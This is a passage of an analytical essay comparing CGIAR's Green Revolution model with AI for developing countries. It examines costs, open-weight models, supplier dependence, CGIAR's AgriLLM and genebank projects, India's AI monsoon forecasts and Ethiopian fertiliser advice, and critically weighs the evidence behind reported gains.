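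The World Bank, a founding sponsor of CGIAR, has not proposed an equivalent research network for AI. The framework it published in August 2026 tells developing countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and only later, if they can afford it, advance the technology by building frontier models. Its advice on international cooperation concerns rules, technical standards and enforcement, and it encourages governments to use forums such as the AI summits that India and other countries have hosted. However, the framework's middle step, adaptation, is close to what national programmes did with IRRI's rice.

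### How far a model resembles a seed

A small team bred IR8 in a few years. Building a frontier AI model costs far more. The World Bank expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, roughly 750 times CGIAR's annual budget of about $1 billion.

That comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because the companies are also building data centres to serve paying customers. The cost of a single machine is a fairer comparison. The World Bank puts the hardware in Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer as of June 2025, at more than $7 billion, or about seven years of CGIAR's budget. CGIAR has always been small beside the rest of agricultural research, but it could lead in breeding tropical rice because few others were trying. A public network with CGIAR's budget could not lead in general-purpose AI, though it might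 lead in AI for a neglected language or disease.

Using a model is much cheaper than building one. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. For models about as good as the first ChatGPT, the price of a million tokens fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. If a million farmers each asked 100 questions a year, and each question and answer took 2,000 tokens, the yearly bill would be $4 million at the old price and $14,000 at the new one. Better models and spoken answers cost more, and someone still has to pay for phones, local data and staff. Whatever the price, seed has the advantage that a farmer can replant saved grain, while a model needs a working computer for every use.

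Crop varieties and AI tools can both fail outside the conditions they were developed for. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on medical practice in rich countries. A British system for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam. Another tool, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

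IRRI's partners abroad could catch such problems by testing new rice in their own fields before release. Little comparable testing exists for AI. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A standing network of local testers may be the most useful part of CGIAR to copy for AI. It would cost far less than a frontier model, and companies have little reason to pay for trials whose results would help their competitors. But it would depend on capable national institutions, which the poorest countries often lack. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy.

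AI models become outdated much faster than crop varieties. A wheat breeder may work for decades on varieties that farmers then grow for years, whereas Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated. If a centre spent five years on one model, it would be obsolete by the time it was released. Local recordings, crop photographs and test questions stay useful for longer because developers can reuse them with later models. They are the closest thing AI has to a genebank, and a better investment than models for a slow-moving public body.

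Seeds are also much harder to misuse than AI models. CGIAR could send rice to anyone who asked because there was little harm anyone could do with it. A general-purpose model that helps a chemist or programmer may also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Collaborative might have to exclude some states or make membership conditional on accepting safety rules. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with the free exchange that made the crop centres useful. A network that shared only narrow tools, such as one for recognising leaf diseases, would avoid most of this problem but give up much of what makes recent AI valuable.

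### Can a public network borrow its models?

A public network could avoid the cost of building a frontier model by starting from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in Southeast Asia and Latin America have already made models for their own languages, SEA-LION and Latam-GPT. According to the World Bank, companies developed more than 250 foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, between 2018 and 2024, and released more than half of them under some form of open licence. A small model adapted to a narrow task can do better than a large one, as happened with detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, so a clinic or a farm adviser may not need the most capable model.

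The network would, however, depend on companies that could stop releasing open models. IRRI's breeders got their parent plants from governments and research stations that were not trying to sell them. A company gives a model away when it expects to earn more in related markets than it loses by doing so, and that expectation can change. Meta, once a leading source of open models, paused work on its most powerful one and released its newer Muse Spark as a closed product. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025.

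The trend is less alarming than those two figures suggest. In the World Bank's yearly data, the share rose from 45 to 50 percent in 2023 and barely moved between 2024 and 2025. The number of open models can also grow while their share shrinks, and one good model is enough to build on. Companies cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. If open releases stopped now and closed models kept improving, the open ones would fall further behind each year. Many health and farming tools would still work as well as they do today, but defences against fraud and hacking would suffer sooner because criminals would have the newer models.

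The larger loss might be bargaining power, since free models push companies to keep their prices down. A public network could protect itself by helping to pay for at least one open model that no company controls, such as Apertus, even if it was somewhat worse than the best. That would cost much less than competing at the frontier, but it would be the kind of recurring expense that CGIAR's donors have been reluctant to cover.

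### Objections about dependence and control

Critics of the Green Revolution in Africa would ask who would set an AI programme's agenda. Timothy Wise and Jomo Kwame Sundaram, in an article carried by allAfrica (2026), describe AGRA as a Western-led effort that dropped its original goals in 2022 after evidence of failure. An AI programme with similar foreign backers could also choose its own targets and drop them when it missed them. Supporters can reply that countries are free to refuse what a CGIAR-style network offers, and that national programmes decided which rice to release. This is a fair answer about individual products, but it does not address who sets priorities. Donors' seats on CGIAR's council depend on how much they have paid, so an AI network would need a different rule if the countries using its work were to direct it.

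Dependence on suppliers is a more immediate worry. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025 for breaking consumer and privacy laws, the company said it might leave the country. A government whose clinics relied on one company's AI would find it hard to enforce its laws against that company. Open-weight models reduce this risk because a supplier cannot withdraw a model that already runs on local computers. But those computers need advanced chips, which a few countries control. Stinckwich and colleagues also warn that without shared computing power and local expertise, openness can still leave countries dependent.

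The World Bank thinks people can overstate the importance of geopolitics, because unreliable electricity, missing data and a lack of training often hold countries back first. That is probably right for the poorest countries, where a chip embargo would make little difference to a clinic without power. Middle-income countries have more to fear from being cut off, and they can better afford their own data centres, but these can also cause disputes. In 2023, during a drought, Uruguayans protested against Google's plan for a data centre that would use a great deal of water, and a publicly owned one would also have needed water.

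## AI for farmers since 2023, compared with the Green Revolution's record

Several prominent forecasts about AI and poor countries compare AI directly with the Green Revolution. CGIAR has also begun to build its own AI tools, and a few projects have reached enough farmers for comparison with the Green Revolution's record.

### Promises of a second Green Revolution

In 2023 Máximo Torero, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, wrote in Project Syndicate that AI and robotics might transform farming again, six decades after the Green Revolution. He expects farmers to grow more with fewer resources and less waste, which would improve on the Green Revolution's environmental record.

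Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could bring a "second Green Revolution" through better crop technology and more efficient supply chains. The essay gives food one short paragraph, and he has in mind AI that helps with research more than chatbots for farmers. He is less confident about poor countries catching up economically than about AI inventing useful things, because corruption and weak institutions could get in the way. Vietnam's experience with high-yielding rice before its farm reforms supports his caution.

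The World Bank made the broadest claim in August 2026, when it said that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim concerns development in general, and it depends on governments quickly closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions. That would be hard, as nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa still lack reliable electricity.

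### CGIAR's own AI projects

CGIAR's AI Hub opened in Abu Dhabi in December 2025 with backing from the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation. The Emirati company AI71 hosts it, according to Arabian Business. CGIAR lists five products for the hub, but only AgriLLM, a language model for farm advice, has a first version. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports separate work on rice genebanks and crop breeding.

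| Project | Backers | Who builds it | Open release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgriLLM | UAE, Gates Foundation and partners | AI71, using other companies' open models | Model weights | First version launched December 2025 |
| Genebank AI, a search tool for seed collections | UAE and Gates Foundation | AI71 and CGIAR | None announced | Work began February 2026 |
| Rice genebank screening | Google.org | IRRI | None announced | 60,000 varieties screened |
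| Breeding model that reads field images | Google.org | Google and CGIAR | None announced | Centres agreeing data standards in March 2026 |

The newspaper Aletihad reported that the AgriLLM team set out to adapt Falcon, the Emirates' own family of open models. But released versions such as *agrillm Qwen3 30B A3B* and *AgriLLM 3.3-70B*, which anyone can download, build on models from Alibaba and Meta. So even a project backed by a wealthy government has relied on large companies' models.

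For the training data, CGIAR staff wrote questions that a farmer, adviser or official might ask, then worked out the answers together. CGIAR's *AgriLLM* describes two workshops in June 2025 that produced more than 860 question-and-answer pairs, and a target of 500 pairs from each centre. A few thousand examples can teach a model what good advice looks like, but they cannot cover every crop and district, so the developers recommend combining the model with software that first looks up relevant documents. Farmers may also ask different questions from the ones staff imagined.

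AI has produced a clearer result in IRRI's genebank. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* reports that researchers used image analysis to screen 60,000 rice varieties for climate resilience in one season, three times as many as in the previous five decades. It also gives a projected return of $30.8 billion over five years, which is hard to believe. That would average more than $6 billion a year, about an eighth of the estimated annual benefit from all CGIAR crop technologies. Breeders must still cross the promising plants, test the offspring and get seed to farmers. Even IR8, a quick success, took four years from cross to release.

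The breeding project with Google should save time at a later step. Breeders judge thousands of plants in the field each season, and CGIAR wants a model to do much of this from drone and smartphone pictures. Before that, its centres have to agree on how to record their data. Jawoo Koo, a researcher at CGIAR's food policy centre, reports in *How can we design better AI for agriculture using better data?* that about half the soybean breeding records could not be combined at first because teams had used different names for the same varieties.

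CGIAR's own researchers doubt that it is ready to use AI well. In the 2025 brief *AI for food systems transformation*, Jones-Garcia, Martins and colleagues report uneven adoption and skills across the centres, and they blame incentives and work culture more than technology. They were writing for funders and asking for investment, so they had some reason to present the problem as one that money could fix. But the soybean records suggest they are right about the cause.

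### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest AI project for farmers so far is in India. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, forecasting when continuous rain would begin where they lived. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that most public forecasts had covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip. That date is a poor guide to when a farmer much further north should sow.

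A team led by the University of Chicago tested seven models against nearly 60 monsoon seasons and combined the best two, from Google and a European forecasting centre, with more than 100 years of Indian rainfall records. A farmer who has seen no rain by late June knows that it must come later, but an ordinary historical average still gives weight to dates that have passed. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) describes how the team addressed this by updating its starting assumptions as the season went on. The forecasts gave probabilities and left the decision to farmers, who know their own land and what seed they can get.

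The 2025 monsoon reached the south early and then stalled for almost three weeks. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the forecast predicted the pause. This was only one season, so the tests on past seasons are better evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

There is less evidence about what farmers gained. The ministry sent messages to 38 million people, but some may never have read them. Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting* cites a survey in which about a quarter of farmers reported changing their plans, but the survey did not measure their harvests.

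The best evidence that forecasts change farming comes from an earlier trial by Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues in about 250 Indian villages. Farmers used to hear that the monsoon had reached the south and then wait for it to arrive. When they got a local forecast about a month ahead, they adjusted their plans, and those who learned that the season would be short planted less land, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. A good forecast can reduce farmers' harvests and still leave them better off, because they waste less seed and labour. The trial came before the AI system, so it is not evidence of what the 2025 messages achieved.

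Some of the money figures are much less reliable. An article on the University of Chicago's website says early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, which is implausibly large for the average effect of a forecast. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects more than $100 in benefits for each dollar the government spends. He is not a neutral judge, because he helps lead the Chicago project and co-founded Precision Development, the non-profit that designed the messages. But his projection is less far-fetched than it sounds, because text messages are cheap. If a year of them cost 15 cents per farmer, the lowest figure the World Bank gives for phone advice, the average farmer would need to gain only $15 to reach that ratio.

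Sending one forecast to millions of people also spreads any mistake widely. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that farmers who sow too early may lose their seedlings and have to pay to sow again. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That month the service also predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early, but the rains came late (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). This missed forecast for Kerala does not show how well the AI models predicted local rain elsewhere.

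### The 38 percent in Ethiopia

CGIAR's NextGen Agroadvisory uses machine learning to tailor fertiliser advice to the site and season. The World Bank credits it with raising wheat yields in Ethiopia by 38 percent. The Bank also reports that more than 50,000 smallholders received the advice, but this does not mean that all of them had larger harvests.

The original documents support a narrower claim. *Empowering Smallholder Wheat Farmers with NextGen Agroadvisory in Ethiopia* (Mesfin, Liben and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50,200 farmers received the advice and 8,316 followed it, though it also gives the second number as 6,800. The 38 percent yield gain comes from pilot plots, which Ethiopia's agriculture ministry compared with local farmers' usual practice, according to the Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT's *NextGen Agroadvisory Boosts Ethiopian Wheat Yields by 38%* (2023). The Alliance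 doesn't mention choosing farmers or plots at random, so better land or keener farmers may explain part of the difference.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of tailored advice. If farmers normally used less fertiliser than the government recommended, the 38 percent gain includes the benefit of using more fertiliser. A test in the previous season is more useful here because it compared the tailored advice with the standard recommendation. Mesfin and colleagues report that yields were 24 percent higher with the tailored advice, still a large gain.

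But most farmers who heard the advice did not follow it. Even if every adopter gained 38 percent, the average gain across all 50,200 farmers would be only about 6 percent, assuming plots of similar size. Many farmers could not get enough fertiliser, which was scarce and very expensive that season. Government advisers passed on the recommendations using the messaging app Telegram, but poor internet coverage made it hard for them to open the advice on their phones. The project recorded no adopters in two of the 16 districts. A private company, Lersha, later combined the advice with credit and insurance, but it reached fewer than 1,000 farmers.

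### Chatbots and phone advice

Farmers in many countries have almost no access to an adviser. In Nigeria, one public adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank. Chatbots could answer many more questions than these advisers can. Early usage figures suggest that people want them, but don't measure whether harvests improved. Farmer.Chat, which the non-profit Digital Green developed with Microsoft Research, reached 250,000 farmers and advisers in five months and answered 75 percent of their questions. An Indian government chatbot handled about 2.7 million queries in 186 days, though these were about a cash benefit rather than crops.

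iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, a chatbot used on more than 200,000 plots in seven African countries, does have yield figures. Its users harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not use it. However, farmers chose whether to sign up, and the World Bank cautions that those who did may have been better managers or had more money for inputs. They might have out-yielded their neighbours anyway.

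Stronger evidence comes from Ama Krushi, a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha. A randomised trial published in 2025 found that it improved rice farmers' methods, increased their harvests and reduced severe crop losses. The estimated benefits at scale were 9 to 15 times the cost. But Ama Krushi began in 2018 with phone calls and recorded messages, and added AI later. The trial is good evidence for cheap phone advice, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot would add.

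AI might lower the cost of advice further, but the estimates are confusing. The World Bank estimates that advice in person costs $30 to $35 per farmer a year, and phone services as little as 15 cents. It suggests that AI could cut the cost of earlier digital services tenfold, but also gives a cost of less than $1 per interaction. Even at 10 cents per interaction, 20 questions a year would cost $2 per farmer, far more than the 15-cent phone service.

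### How these tools compare with the new seed

AI advice also depends on other resources, which the poorest farmers often lack. Only 15 percent of rural Africa has internet access, according to the World Bank, and more than 600 million people have no reliable electricity. Dragusha and Brown (2025), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, note that men in Africa have better access to mobile phones than women. India's forecasts avoided some of these problems because they worked on a basic phone, but farmers still need the right seed in time to act on a forecast. Personalised advice also requires records of soil conditions and of who farms which land, and many governments do not have them.

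Farmers who are late to use AI may lose less than late adopters did in the Green Revolution, when farmers without the new seed suffered as grain prices fell. If AI advice raised harvests widely, farmers without phones could suffer too, but no project has yet shown gains large enough to affect prices. Information is also easy to share. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, passed the 2025 forecast on to his neighbours. He also switched to more lucrative crops because he expected the season to be long enough for them. If millions of farmers switched to the same crops after one message, they could push down the price of those crops.

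Matching advice to local conditions is a more serious problem. Advice that is sound in Kenya's Rift Valley can be harmful in Bihar, and a language model may present it as equally reliable in both places. Koo describes a phone survey in East Africa that seemed to show remote farmers eagerly adopting new technology, because only the richer ones had phones. A model trained on such data would have little information about the poorest farmers. Koo reports that models trained on local data often do better than larger general ones, but collecting that data requires funding.

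Farmers also have few ways to correct a tool that gives bad advice. They could judge a new rice variety by looking at a neighbour's field, but a chatbot's advice is harder to judge because a poor harvest after following it might be due to the weather. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025) found in a case study of Farmer.Chat in four countries that the tool improved access to personal advice but still leaned towards one-way communication. In *Beyond the algorithm*, sociologist Ayorinde Ogunyiola describes a better arrangement in Kenya, where the public agricultural research organisation runs a call centre alongside its digital services, and farmers who found the graphs confusing asked for simple icons instead. An open model such as AgriLLM would let a national programme make deeper changes, if it had engineers able to make them.

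Supporters of AI advice can reply that it requires fewer purchases than new seed did and may spread much faster. The argument is strong for weather forecasts, because sowing on a better date costs nothing extra and India's forecasts reached 38 million farmers in a single season. Advice can also reduce spending: Indian chilli growers in one project reportedly got 21 percent higher yields with 9 percent less pesticide. The argument is weaker for fertiliser advice, which was of little use to the Ethiopian farmers who could not get fertiliser.

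Dragusha and Brown think AI is unlikely to benefit African smallholders much in the near future. Many of their examples are drones, sensors and paid satellite services, which cost far more than a text message. The Chicago team is now working with Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria on forecasts like India's. That work will be a better test of whether cheap AI advice can help African farmers.
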